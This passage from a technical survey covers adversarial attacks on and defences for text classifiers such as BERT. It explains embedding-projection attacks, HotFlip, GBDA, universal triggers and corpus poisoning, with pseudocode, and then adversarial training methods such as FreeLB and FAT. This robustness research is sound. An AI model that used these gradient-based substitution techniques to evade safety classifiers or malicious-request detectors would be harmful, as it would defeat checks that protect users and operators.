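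Certifying more words at once is harder. With two perturbed words, the average L2 radius for the three-layer Yelp model was 0.035, about half that for one word, and the two-word test used shorter sentences. FGSM normally perturbs every word. Shi and colleagues also removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation to get tighter bounds, and left out BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

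Later methods certify larger radii. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) reported average radii 28 times as large as the previous best. Its method uses zonotopes, which describe each value as a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, so that errors with a common source can cancel.

In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved the bound on products. Because (A − x)(B − y) cannot be negative, it gives another valid lower bound, which is tight at the opposite corner of the region. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so their method searches for the best weight for each product. They perturbed one word at a time under an L1 limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes. The certified radii were up to 3.6 times those of Shi and colleagues'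 method on six-layer models, and up to about 2.7 times on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. With one layer, there was little difference.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) instead looks for the exact minimum perturbation, where the upper and lower bounds meet. Exact methods are practical only for small networks because the problem is NP-hard even for a simple ReLU network.

For BERT-tiny at ε = 0.002, Zhang and colleagues' certificate covered 95% of the predictions and their attack broke 2%, so the two bounds together leave 3% undecided. They enlarged the certificate's sampled error term by a safety factor of 1.5, but the certificate is still not a complete proof. They also report that the gap between certificate and attack is larger in wider models.

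For BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, a tester will usually have only the upper bound. A median flip threshold of 0.006 then means that at least half of the tested predictions have a robust radius of at most 0.006, and the true median radius may be much smaller.

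## Turning perturbed embeddings back into words

When a sign step flips a prediction, the perturbed vectors do not correspond to any text. Replacing each vector with the nearest token produces text, but it either restores the original words or changes too many of them. Attacks that use the same gradient to choose among real words work much better, including on BERT.

### What nearest-neighbour projection does

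Ordinary text can only produce the 30,522 rows of BERT's embedding table, and a sign step practically never lands exactly on one of them.

Nearest-neighbour projection replaces the perturbed vector with the token whose embedding lies closest, usually in Euclidean distance. Let d be the difference between a candidate token's embedding and the original's. The candidate is closer to the perturbed vector than the original is when ‖δ − d‖ < ‖δ‖, which simplifies to

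2 δ·d > ‖d‖²

Let d be the vector from the original word's embedding to a candidate word's embedding. For a sign step δ = εs, where s is the vector of signs, the nearest word changes once ε exceeds ‖d‖² / (2 s·d). If s·d is negative, the step moves away from that candidate for any ε.

A toy classifier represents each token with two coordinates and scores a review by computing a weighted sum of them. It gives "film was dull" a score of −0.14. Scores below zero mean "negative", so the classification is correct. The attack tries to raise the score. Each word has one close neighbour, and all other tokens are too far away to matter.

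| Word | Neighbour | Difference d | Gradient of the score | Word changes at ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | movie | (0.08, −0.06) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.036 |
| was | is | (−0.06, 0.10) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.043 |
| dull | slow | (−0.01, −0.06) | (2.9, −0.1) | 0.037 |

The absolute values of the gradient entries add up to 5, so the sign step raises the score by 5ε and flips the prediction at ε = 0.028.

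| ε | Score of the perturbed embeddings | Text after projection | Score of that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.04 | film was dull | −0.14 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | film was dull | −0.14 |
| 0.04 | 0.06 | movie was slow | −0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.11 | movie is slow | −0.01 |

Below ε = 0.036 the projection undoes the attack completely, and by 0.043 it has replaced every word. The projected text is still classified as negative at ε = 0.05, although the classification of the perturbed embeddings flipped at 0.028. The replacement "slow" lowers the score by 0.02. The projection produces it because the sign step moved the second coordinate as far as the first, even though the second hardly affects the score.

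With 768 coordinates, the gap between flipping the prediction and changing a word is probably much wider. A word changes only when the step's length times the cosine of the angle between δ and d exceeds half the length of d. Most directions in such a space are nearly perpendicular. If the directions were random, the best-aligned of 30,000 tokens would have a cosine of about 0.16, so the step would have to be about three times as long as the distance to that token. For a token at distance 1, this would require ε ≈ 0.11 and a step twice as long as an average BERT-base embedding. Real gradients and embeddings are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but if the prediction flipped at ε = 0.003, the perturbed embeddings would almost certainly project back to the original text.

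Many words tend to change at about the same ε, because the sign step has the same length at every token and, at least in BERT-tiny, nearest-token distances fall in a fairly narrow range. At very large ε, the projection returns the token whose embedding has the largest dot product with the sign pattern, regardless of the original word.

In code, the projection is one matrix product per text:

```
P      = E + delta
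dist   = |table|^2 - 2 * P @ table.T     # constant |P|^2 left out
dist   = infinity for reserved and special tokens
new    = argmin of dist at each allowed position
text   = tokenizer.decode(new)
result = model(tokenizer(text))
```

The last two lines matter because the chosen tokens may change when they are decoded into text and tokenized again. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "jui" and "cy", which join into "juicy" but are then tokenized as "juic" and "y". In RoBERTa, a word's nearest neighbour may also be the same word without its leading space, so the substitution changes the token but barely changes the text.

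### How much of the attack survives

In *Adversarial Texts with Gradient Methods*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2018) measured accuracy before and after projection. They attacked convolutional networks that used GloVe, a published set of 300-dimensional word vectors, and searched for neighbours among about 2.2 million entries. Two of their datasets were Reuters news items, one with two categories and the other with five. The table gives accuracy under the sign step.

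| Dataset | Unaltered | Perturbed embeddings, every ε tested | Words, ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.30 | ε = 0.35 | ε = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 87.9% | 12.1% | 67.7% | 40.7% | 19.9% | 13.3% |
| Reuters, two classes | 98.5% | 1.5% | 96.8% | 91.1% | 79.3% | 65.0% |
| Reuters, five classes | 87.0% | 11.3% | 84.6% | 79.5% | 71.6% | 58.8% |

On the two-class tasks, the accuracy on perturbed embeddings equals the model's original error rate (100% − 87.9% = 12.1%), as it would if the attack had reversed every prediction, including the wrong ones. So even the smallest ε tested was more than enough to defeat the classifier in embedding space. But once projected back into words, the same perturbations lowered the model's accuracy on the two-class Reuters set by less than two points.

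Gong and colleagues call the projection a "strong denoising process" and compensate by making the perturbation larger. In the three sign-step examples they print, these larger perturbations changed 9% to 20% of the words, and one news item ended up with funds that "hovered at 6 - 3 Category 4 Q2". Their best texts came from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly searches for the shortest path across the decision boundary. It often changed only one word, though one of its replacements turned "cliché" into "TahitiNut". A step along the gradient itself produced a cleaner change, from "4/10" to "7/10" in a film review, but this alters the reviewer's verdict, so the classifier's changed prediction may be correct.

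### The comparison with word-substitution attacks

Xu and colleagues tuned six attacks to do about the same damage to the classifier, then compared the texts they produced. This is fairer than comparing success rates, because any attack can succeed by wrecking the text. The sign step, the raw-gradient step and DeepFool, each run for five iterations, perturb all the embeddings and project them back to words. TYC, an attack by Tsai and colleagues, also projects perturbed vectors, but swaps in the resulting words one at a time. TextFooler, which requires only the model's class scores, finds important words by deleting each in turn and replaces them with synonyms that fit. HotFlip uses the gradient to rank substitutions of real words.

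The table shows the results on Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens. The model, an LSTM with an attention layer, classified 96.8% of the unaltered reviews correctly. BLEU measures overlap in words and phrases, and identical texts score 100. Similarity is the cosine between sentence vectors, times 100.

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | BLEU | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign step, projected | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |
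| Raw gradient, projected | 77.8% | 4.6 | −20.9 |
| DeepFool, projected | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| TYC | 75.3% | 41.2 | −7.6 |
| HotFlip | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |

A BLEU of 2.7 means almost nothing of the review was left. Even when Xu and colleagues tuned the sign step to lower accuracy only to 93.0%, BLEU fell to 34.6, whereas HotFlip lowered accuracy to 92.5% with a BLEU of 92.6. They computed BLEU only on texts that fooled the classifier. TYC's BLEU of 41.2 suggests that much of the loss comes from replacing every word at once, and the rest from picking words by distance.

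They concluded that mapping perturbed embeddings directly to words does not work for language. Their evidence comes from two LSTMs and a convolutional network, all using GloVe vectors. They tested BERT only on texts that TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler had generated against the other classifiers, so they never tested the projected sign step on BERT. Nothing about BERT suggests that the projection would work better there, since its problems come from the geometry of the embedding table.

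Xu and colleagues had crowd workers judge texts from the three best attacks, and found that each attack sometimes flipped the sentiment of the review itself. Automatic checks can miss this failure and worse ones. For example, a BERT model trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable rated the incoherent text from the raw-gradient attack as very acceptable.

### Projecting repeatedly, with few words allowed to change

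Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, made two changes that got projection to work on a transformer. One was to add a penalty on the sum of the perturbation's L2 norms across tokens. This pushes most of the norms to zero and leaves a few large ones, so only a few words change.

They used cosine similarity to find the word embedding closest to each perturbed vector. A small step projects back to the same sentence, where the gradient is the same, so an attack that restarts from the projected sentence loops forever. To avoid this, their method saves every sentence it has produced. If the projection gives one of these again, the attack continues from the unprojected vectors, and the perturbation grows until some word changes. The attack then restarts from the new sentence and computes a new gradient there.

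The target was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned as a classifier. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 0.4% on AG News and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews, with an average sentence similarity of 0.87 on both. So projection can work, but the successful version has little in common with FGSM beyond using the gradient. Some of its changes also alter facts in the text, such as changing "0 for food quality" to "1 for food quality".

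### Letting a decoder write the text

A decoder avoids nonsense words because it learns to produce plausible sentences. *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations* (Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas, 2024) uses BERT to compress a news item into a 512-number vector. It then applies FGSM to that vector with ε = 0.05, and an LSTM decoder turns the result into a new text. The attack counts as successful if the victim correctly classifies the text decoded from the original vector but assigns a different class to the text decoded from the perturbed one.

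On AG News, 27.7% of sports items became world news. Of the technology items, 18.2% became business news and 14.5% became world news, while only 2.4% of world news items became sports.

These rates are little evidence of BERT's robustness, because the victim was an LSTM with 90% accuracy and BERT served only as the encoder. The decoder also rewrote stories before any attack. In one of the paper's examples, a report on American cyclists winning Olympic medals became a story about Indian and Australian cricket. In another, a report on Burundi calling for sanctions became one about Israeli troops in Gaza. Training rewarded the decoder for both reproducing the original text token by token and keeping its category, but in these examples it kept only the category, which is all the success criterion requires. An adversarial text made from the first example is therefore a perturbed version of the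 cricket story, which a reader would not connect to the report on cyclists.

Sooksatra and colleagues don't report a control with random signs either, so some of the 27.7% may have changed only because the decoder's output changes whenever its input does.

Using a masked language model, which is trained like BERT to fill in hidden words, keeps the text closer to the original because the model predicts one word per position. *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* (2022) describes an attack by Yuan and colleagues that feeds perturbed embeddings to such a model's output layer and takes the words it predicts. This attack chooses words by how well they fit the surrounding sentence instead of how close they are in the embedding table.

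*Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Waghela, Sen and Rakshit, 2024) gives an update formula that adds a sign step to the input tokens, which are labels and have no gradient. The method then projects them with ResNet, an image classifier. As written, neither step makes sense for text, so the method is hard to reproduce.

### Ranking real substitutions

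Projection finds the most harmful vector and then looks for a word near it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, skipped the vector and asked which real substitution the gradient predicts will do the most harm. They wrote each token as a one-hot vector. Replacing token w with token v lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the first-order change in the loss is the difference between two derivatives. In terms of embeddings, it is

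score(w → v) = (E_v − E_w) · g

where E_v and E_w are the two tokens' embeddings and g is the loss gradient at that position, the same gradient whose signs FGSM uses. "The film was dull." has five ordinary tokens, so there are 5 × 30,521 = 152,605 possible single substitutions. One forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix product score them all, whereas trying each one would take 152,605 forward passes.

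In the toy review, the replacement words' products with the score's gradient are 0.07 for "movie", 0.08 for "is" and −0.02 for "slow". An attacker who ranks the replacements by these products would use the first two and keep "dull" instead of replacing it with "slow". The result, "Movie is dull", scores 0.01 and is classified as positive. The attack had failed with the projected text, which replaced all three words.

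The first-order score is exact in the toy example because a weighted sum is linear, but it is only an approximation for a real classifier. The score grows in proportion to the distance between two embeddings, so distant tokens can score highest even though the linear estimate is least reliable over long distances. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient-based ranking with the true effect of each swap. The top-ranked token was the best one only 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. The paper attacked search models that compare queries and passages as vectors, so the figures for a BERT classifier may differ.

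The fix is to shortlist candidates with the gradient, then choose among them by running forward passes. Su and colleagues tested 150 candidates at each step. HotFlip as they ran it takes all 150 from one random position, while their version takes the best five from each of 30 positions. Their version raised the success rate against one of the search models by 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another.

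In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) compared ranking with projection in an attack that searches for a few words that cause errors when placed in front of any input. The projection version took a small gradient step from each word's embedding and moved to the nearest token, while the ranking version used HotFlip's score. Ranking converged faster, and they used it for all their experiments. One trigger they found, "zoning tapping fiennes", lowered an LSTM's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

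### How few words are left under strict rules

Ranking real words ensures that someone could type the resulting text, but the substitution may change its meaning. The most damaging substitute for "good" may well be "bad", in which case the classifier is right to change its answer.

Ebrahimi and colleagues designed HotFlip mainly to change single characters, which usually leaves the text understandable to a reader. It fooled a character-level news classifier on more than 90% of the items, even when they counted only errors made with 90% confidence. For word changes, they required the two words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they did not allow the attack to change common function words or swap two forms of the same word. Under these rules, with one or two changes allowed, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples against a convolutional network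 on SST, or 2% of the sentences that the model had classified correctly.

The 2% figure is compatible with HotFlip's strong results in Xu and colleagues' comparison, because their version allowed up to seven word changes and they describe no such rules. A classifier's measured robustness to word changes depends heavily on which words the tester accepts as substitutes.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, built the restriction into the search. The fast gradient projection method works as follows:

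1. Adjust the GloVe vectors with counter-fitting, an existing technique that pushes antonyms apart, and list as synonyms of each word those within a distance of 0.5.
2. Compute the gradient once and score every synonym with the same product as HotFlip.
3. Take the best synonym for each word, then make the single substitution with the highest score.
4. Repeat with a new gradient until the prediction changes, up to a limit of 25% of the words.

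The "projection" in the method's name is the part of the difference between two word embeddings that lies along the gradient. The method never projects a perturbed vector onto a token. The linear estimate should also be more accurate for synonyms than over the whole vocabulary, because synonyms' embeddings are close together.

On 200 AG News items, the gradient method lowered accuracy from 87.5% to 37.5% for a convolutional network and from 90.5% to 31.0% for an LSTM. A genetic algorithm that searched the same kind of synonyms lowered accuracy somewhat further, to 30.0% and 26.5%. But for the LSTM it took 47,142 seconds, about 13 hours, compared with 29 seconds for the gradient method. Averaged over models and datasets, the gradient method was about 20 times as fast as the next fastest synonym attack.

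Wang and colleagues also tested an older attack by Papernot and colleagues that is closer to FGSM. It picks the word whose embedding, minus the original word's, best matches the signs of the gradient. With the same synonyms, it left the convolutional network at 72.0% accuracy. A likely reason it did not lower accuracy further is that it ignores the sizes of the gradient entries, although Sadrizadeh and colleagues describe it as replacing random words, which would also weaken it. None of the models attacked in these experiments was a transformer.

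### Searching over mixtures of tokens

Guo and colleagues attacked BERT itself with GBDA, short for gradient-based distributional attack. It gives every position a probability for every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings:

e(πᵢ) = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ Eⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. The derivative of the loss with respect to πᵢⱼ is Eⱼ · gᵢ, and the difference between two such derivatives is HotFlip's score. GBDA therefore uses the same information as HotFlip, but it takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Its vectors stay within the region that the real tokens span, whereas a sign step can leave it.

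A mixture of tokens is not a text, so GBDA keeps each mixture close to a single token. Before each softmax, it adds random noise to the underlying numbers and divides the result by a temperature, a technique called Gumbel-softmax. As the temperature approaches zero, each draw approaches a single token. The attack adjusts the probabilities for 100 iterations to minimise the sum of three terms: the correct class's lead over the others, the text's improbability under a language model, and its difference in meaning from the original, estimated by BERTScore. It then draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities and stops at the first one the model misclassifies.

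On 1,000 test inputs per task, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB and from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp. Guo and colleagues computed these figures after converting the tokens to text and tokenizing it again, which changed about 2% of the tokens. The attack took about 20 seconds per example.

They also attacked RoBERTa without using its gradients, by optimising the probabilities against GPT-2 and then drawing up to 1,000 texts per input until RoBERTa misclassified one. Its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 10.7% on AG News and from 95.2% to 17.4% on IMDB. A white-box attack on one model can thus produce text that causes errors in another model whose weights the attacker has never seen.

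The low accuracies are measured against the original labels, which may no longer be correct for some of the printed examples. In a sentence pair about pesticide limits, the attack changed "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value" in the second sentence, and the model switched from "contradiction" to "entailment", as many readers would. Average sentence similarity on AG News was 0.82, but changing a single word like "no" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely affecting such a score.

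GBDA can only replace tokens, because adding or deleting one would shift every later position. It also has to adjust about 3.9 million numbers for a text of 128 tokens, even though most successful examples change only a few words.

### From 2022 to 2026

Later methods restricted which replacements an attack could use. *TextGrad* (2022) runs a version of PGD over token choices, but takes its candidates from a masked language model and penalises replacements that make the sentence less fluent. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) uses Gumbel-softmax to pick word pieces, with limits on length and visual difference so that the result looks like a misspelling.

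*SPARTA* (2025) still used GBDA as a white-box baseline in its tests of models that find objects in images from a written description. Its own attack searches the latent space of a text autoencoder, as Sooksatra and colleagues do, but without using the victim model's gradients. *PivotAttack* (2026) lists HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as the white-box work. Its own attack belongs to a newer group that uses only the predicted label.

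*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also tries the HotFlip score outside attacks, using it to choose token changes in a model's published reasoning so that a copy trained on that reasoning is a worse model.

*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) returns to small continuous changes. It represents each token in the input to FinBERT, a version of BERT for financial language, as a mixture of tokens with 99.994% of the weight on the original. It then computes how the model responds to small shifts in the mixture, without sampling a text. Like FGSM, this measures local sensitivity, but only in directions that lead towards real tokens.

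For text with a strict format, even a fluent substitution may not be a valid attack. *WADBERT* (2026) tests a BERT-based detector of malicious web requests and finds that it has limited robustness against A2T-MLM, an attack that uses the gradient to choose which words to change. The altered requests can score above 0.9 for similarity to the originals, but according to the paper, such scores do not guarantee that a request is still valid or still malicious.

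## Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training adds perturbed inputs to a model's training data and recomputes the perturbations as the weights change. It has slightly improved the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary text and, in one set of experiments, greatly improved their resistance to attacks that change the words themselves. However, training on single-step perturbations can fail in a way that a single-step test will not reveal.

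### The loop and its cost

The trainer wants weights that keep the loss low even at the worst perturbation within the limit. Finding the true worst case is impractical, so a gradient step stands in for it. The usual objective mixes the loss on the ordinary embeddings e with the loss on the perturbed ones:

α J(e) + (1 − α) J(e + δ)

With α = 0.5 and a sign step, one update looks like this:

```
E     = embedding_table[token_ids]
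clean = cross_entropy(model(E), labels)
backpropagate 0.5 * clean       # gradients for the weights and for E
g     = gradient for E
delta = eps * sign(g * allowed) # held constant from here on
E     = embedding_table[token_ids]
adv   = cross_entropy(model(E + delta), labels)
backpropagate 0.5 * adv         # adds to the weights' gradients
update the weights and clear the gradients
```

Hoque and colleagues use an equal mix of the clean and perturbed losses, and Miyato and colleagues add the two. Sajad U P adds half the perturbed loss to the whole clean loss and describes this as equal weighting, but the perturbed loss gets only a third of the total weight. Yang and colleagues train only on perturbed embeddings.

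When the loss combines clean and perturbed embeddings, each update takes two backward passes, one for each. The clean pass computes gradients for both the weights and the embeddings, so the perturbation needs no extra pass. If the perturbation starts from a random point instead of the original embeddings, the update needs a third pass to compute the gradient at that point.

Training with K-step PGD takes K + 1 passes, K to build the perturbation and one to update the weights. With ten steps, Yang and colleagues took about two hours to train BERT-base for one epoch (a full pass through the training data) on the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, using one graphics card. Hoque and colleagues report that sign steps added 10% to 15% to the training time per epoch. That is less than expected from the number of passes, since doubling the passes in every other epoch should increase the total time by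 about half.

### Better accuracy on ordinary text

Miyato and colleagues trained an LSTM on perturbed embeddings to make it more accurate on ordinary text. With their virtual variant, which computes perturbations without labels, they also trained on 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. In control experiments, they replaced the computed perturbations with random noise.

| Training | Error on IMDB |
|---|---|
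| Baseline | 7.39% |
| Random noise, labelled reviews | 7.20% |
| Adversarial, labelled reviews | 6.21% |
| Random noise, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial, labelled and unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

The drop in error rate from 7.39% to 5.91% means about 370 fewer errors on the 25,000 test reviews. Part of the improvement comes from the unlabelled reviews, since adding them also lowered the error rate of training with random noise. When both methods used the same reviews, choosing the perturbation's direction by gradient gave an error rate 0.9 to 1.0 points lower than random noise did.

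Adversarial training also rearranged the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. Afterwards it was the nineteenth-nearest. A small perturbation could no longer move a review as far towards the opposite classification.

Virtual adversarial training did not help on every dataset. On Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short review snippets with 9,596 training examples, it raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%, while ordinary adversarial training lowered it to 16.8%. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the loss on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the loss on the few labelled ones, making the model's predictions more stable but less accurate.

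Zhu and colleagues brought the idea to BERT and RoBERTa with FreeLB. Standard PGD training discards the weight gradients from its intermediate steps, although each backward pass can produce them at almost no extra cost. FreeLB keeps them:

1. Start from a small random perturbation.
2. Run one backward pass at the perturbed embeddings. Add 1/K of the weight gradients to a running total, and use the embedding gradient to take an L2 step, staying within the limit.
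3. Repeat until there have been K passes.
4. Update the weights once with the total.

The model trains on K versions of each text, each farther from the original than the last. This takes K backward passes instead of K + 1.

On the GLUE test sets, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. RoBERTa-large's rose from 88.5 to 88.8, though the FreeLB result came from an ensemble of seven models per task. BERT-base improved from 66.4 to 70.1 on RTE, where the model decides whether one text implies another, but only from 93.5 to 93.6 on SST-2, and it lost about a point on a paraphrase task. These overall gains, though uneven across tasks, contrast with results for image classifiers, which usually lose accuracy under adversarial training, by as much as 10% on CIFAR-10 and 15% on ImageNet according to Zhu and colleagues.

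FreeLB worked better when the dropout pattern stayed the same across the K steps. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, RoBERTa-large's median score over five training runs was 67.6 without FreeLB, 69.3 with FreeLB and fresh dropout at each step, and 71.1 with FreeLB and a fixed dropout pattern.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how far the loss could rise close to each text. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00051 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.00030 after FreeLB. On CoLA, the median rise after standard PGD training was 0.0128, about 21 times the figure for ordinary fine-tuning on the same task. These results show that FreeLB flattens the loss around correctly classified texts. But rises this small would not change a confident prediction, so they are weak evidence about resistance to an attacker, which Zhu and colleagues were not aiming for.

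### Fast Adversarial Training

Yang and colleagues aimed to defend against word substitutions. Many such defences train on lists of synonyms and work poorly when the attacker uses a different list, but perturbing the embeddings requires no list. Their method, Fast Adversarial Training (FAT), takes a single L2 step instead of several, on the grounds that single-step and multi-step perturbations mostly agree in sign, and uses the saved computation to train for more epochs.

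FAT chooses its starting point from the previous epoch. When Yang and colleagues compared the perturbations of the same texts in successive epochs, 77% to 97% of the coordinates had the same sign. So the start keeps the old signs and draws new sizes at random:

δ₀ = u · sign(δ′) / √(768n)

δ = δ₀ + ε g / ‖g‖₂

Here δ′ is the text's perturbation from the previous epoch, n is its number of tokens, each entry of u is a random number between 0 and 0.05, and g is the gradient at e + δ₀. With ε = 0.2, the starting perturbation δ₀ has a length of about 0.03, a seventh of the length of the step that follows. The trainer must store a sign for every coordinate of every training text. For IMDB, assuming one token per word, that is about 5 billion signs, or 640 megabytes at one bit each.

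They then attacked 800 test texts per dataset with TextFooler, BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which all change the text itself. BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from a masked language model, and TextBugger mixes word changes with character changes. DBpedia consists of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, and the task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question.

| Model, dataset and training | Unaltered | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger |
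|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB, ordinary | 95.0% | 24.5% | 20.3% | 48.7% |
| BERT, IMDB, FAT | 95.0% | 70.8% | 55.1% | 75.0% |
| BERT, AG News, ordinary | 94.9% | 20.5% | 6.5% | 42.7% |
| BERT, AG News, FAT | 95.1% | 62.3% | 48.0% | 63.6% |
| BERT, QNLI, ordinary | 90.6% | 5.3% | 3.5% | 10.9% |
| BERT, QNLI, FAT | 91.1% | 48.3% | 33.0% | 44.3% |
| BERT, DBpedia, ordinary | 99.3% | 19.0% | 28.4% | 53.3% |
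| BERT, DBpedia, FAT | 99.4% | 92.0% | 81.3% | 92.9% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, ordinary | 95.5% | 14.5% | 5.6% | 25.5% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB, FAT | 95.6% | 74.4% | 55.1% | 76.8% |

These improvements are large, and accuracy on unaltered text did not fall. BERT's accuracy also rose under GBDA, an attack that uses the model's own gradients to search for substitutions. It increased from 0.4% to 46.8% on IMDB, from 0.4% to 26.5% on AG News and from 16.3% to 42.3% on QNLI.

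FAT was not the best defence in every test. Flooding-X, a training method that keeps the loss from falling to zero, did better on QNLI under GBDA, with 47.8% accuracy. FAT also gave little protection against MAYA, an attack that both rephrases whole sentences and substitutes words. Accuracy on IMDB under MAYA was 4.3% with ordinary fine-tuning, 8.8% with FAT and 9.3% with Flooding-X.

### How much of the gain comes from longer training

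Yang and colleagues trained the FAT models for 30 epochs and the competing methods for 10 to match the computation. Five-step PGD needs six backward passes per text per epoch, so 10 epochs of it take as much computation as 30 epochs of FAT. The comparison is fair for someone with a fixed amount of computation, but it can't show that single-step perturbations are better to train on. Their results after 10 epochs suggest that single-step perturbations are not better. The table gives BERT's accuracy under TextFooler.

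| Dataset | PGD, 10 epochs | FAT, 10 epochs | Flooding-X | FAT, 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 26.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 70.8% |
| AG News | 37.2% | 37.1% | 42.4% | 62.3% |
| QNLI | 28.1% | 29.1% | 27.9% | 48.3% |

After 10 epochs, FAT matched PGD on two datasets and did worse than Flooding-X on two. When Yang and colleagues also trained PGD for 30 epochs on IMDB, it did slightly better than the version of FAT that starts from random noise and slightly worse than the full version, but took three times as long to train. FAT's practical advantage is that it reaches about the same robustness with a third of the computation.

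Starting from old gradient signs seems to matter much less than the number of epochs. Compared with a random start, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler by 1.2 to 3.5 points, but on AG News it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points under BERT-Attack and 2.3 under TextBugger. With 800 test texts, an accuracy near 70% has a margin of error of about 3 points, so several of these differences could be due to chance.

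FAT's lead over other methods also depends on the model. On IMDB with BERT, FAT beat the best competitor under TextFooler by 30 points, but Yang and colleagues copied the competitors' scores from the Flooding-X paper. They ran the competitors themselves on RoBERTa, where TAVAT, another method that perturbs embeddings, reached 66.8%, less than 8 points behind FAT.

A more serious gap is that no model was fine-tuned in the ordinary way for 30 epochs. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 24.5% to 70.8% came from the perturbations and how much from training three times as long.

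Longer training could raise the measured robustness without making the model harder to fool. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, found that badly calibrated language classifiers can look robust because attacks can't get the information they need from the confidence scores. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 25 and deleting a word cuts the lead to 20. In 32-bit arithmetic, both leads give a probability of exactly 1, so an attack that relies on the probability can't detect the word's effect. Dividing all the scores by 10 before the softmax changes no prediction, but the probabilities become 0.92 and 0.88, so the attack can detect the effect.

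Raina and colleagues call this division temperature scaling and urge testers to include it in robustness evaluations. Yang and colleagues report no such check. The GBDA results do not replace that check, because miscalibration can mask gradients too. FAT's models may be well calibrated, but finding out would require rerunning the attacks at several temperatures.

### Choosing ε and the number of epochs

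Yang and colleagues tried seven values of ε from 0.1 to 1.0. On IMDB, AG News and QNLI, BERT's ordinary accuracy barely changed between 0.1 and 0.4, and its accuracy under TextFooler attacks peaked at 0.2. Both fell above 0.4, with the largest drop in ordinary accuracy on QNLI. Even the worst setting beat all the competing defences, though those had trained for fewer epochs.

Yang, Liu and He (2024), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the work, also varied the number of epochs from 10 to 40. Robustness rose quickly at first, then more slowly after 30 epochs on AG News and QNLI. On IMDB it fell slightly, which they attributed to perturbations becoming too similar from one epoch to the next. They also tried refreshing each perturbation only every second or third epoch and reusing it in between. Compared with refreshing every epoch, refreshing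 every second epoch takes three quarters of the computation and lowered accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB from 70.8% to 68.8%. Refreshing every third epoch takes two thirds of the computation and lowered accuracy to 64.0%.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on single-step attacks has a known failure on images. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on FGSM images with ε = 8/255, then attacked them with 50-step PGD from ten random starts. When training used a random start, they drew each pixel's initial change from between −ε and ε, took a sign step and clipped the total change to the same range. The perturbation lengths below follow from that procedure.

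| Start | Step | Perturbation length, share of maximum | Unaltered | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ε | 100% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| Random | ε | 82% | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 1.25ε | 89% | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 2ε | 100% | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The models with no robustness still classify unaltered images well. They had learned to classify correctly at the points where the single step lands, but not at the points between there and the original input. Suppose the correct class's lead at a fraction t of the full step is 1 − 6t(1 − t). The lead is 1 at both the original input and the end of the step, so the defence passes an FGSM test. Halfway along, the lead is −0.5 and the prediction is wrong. PGD, moving in quarter steps, reaches that point on its second step.

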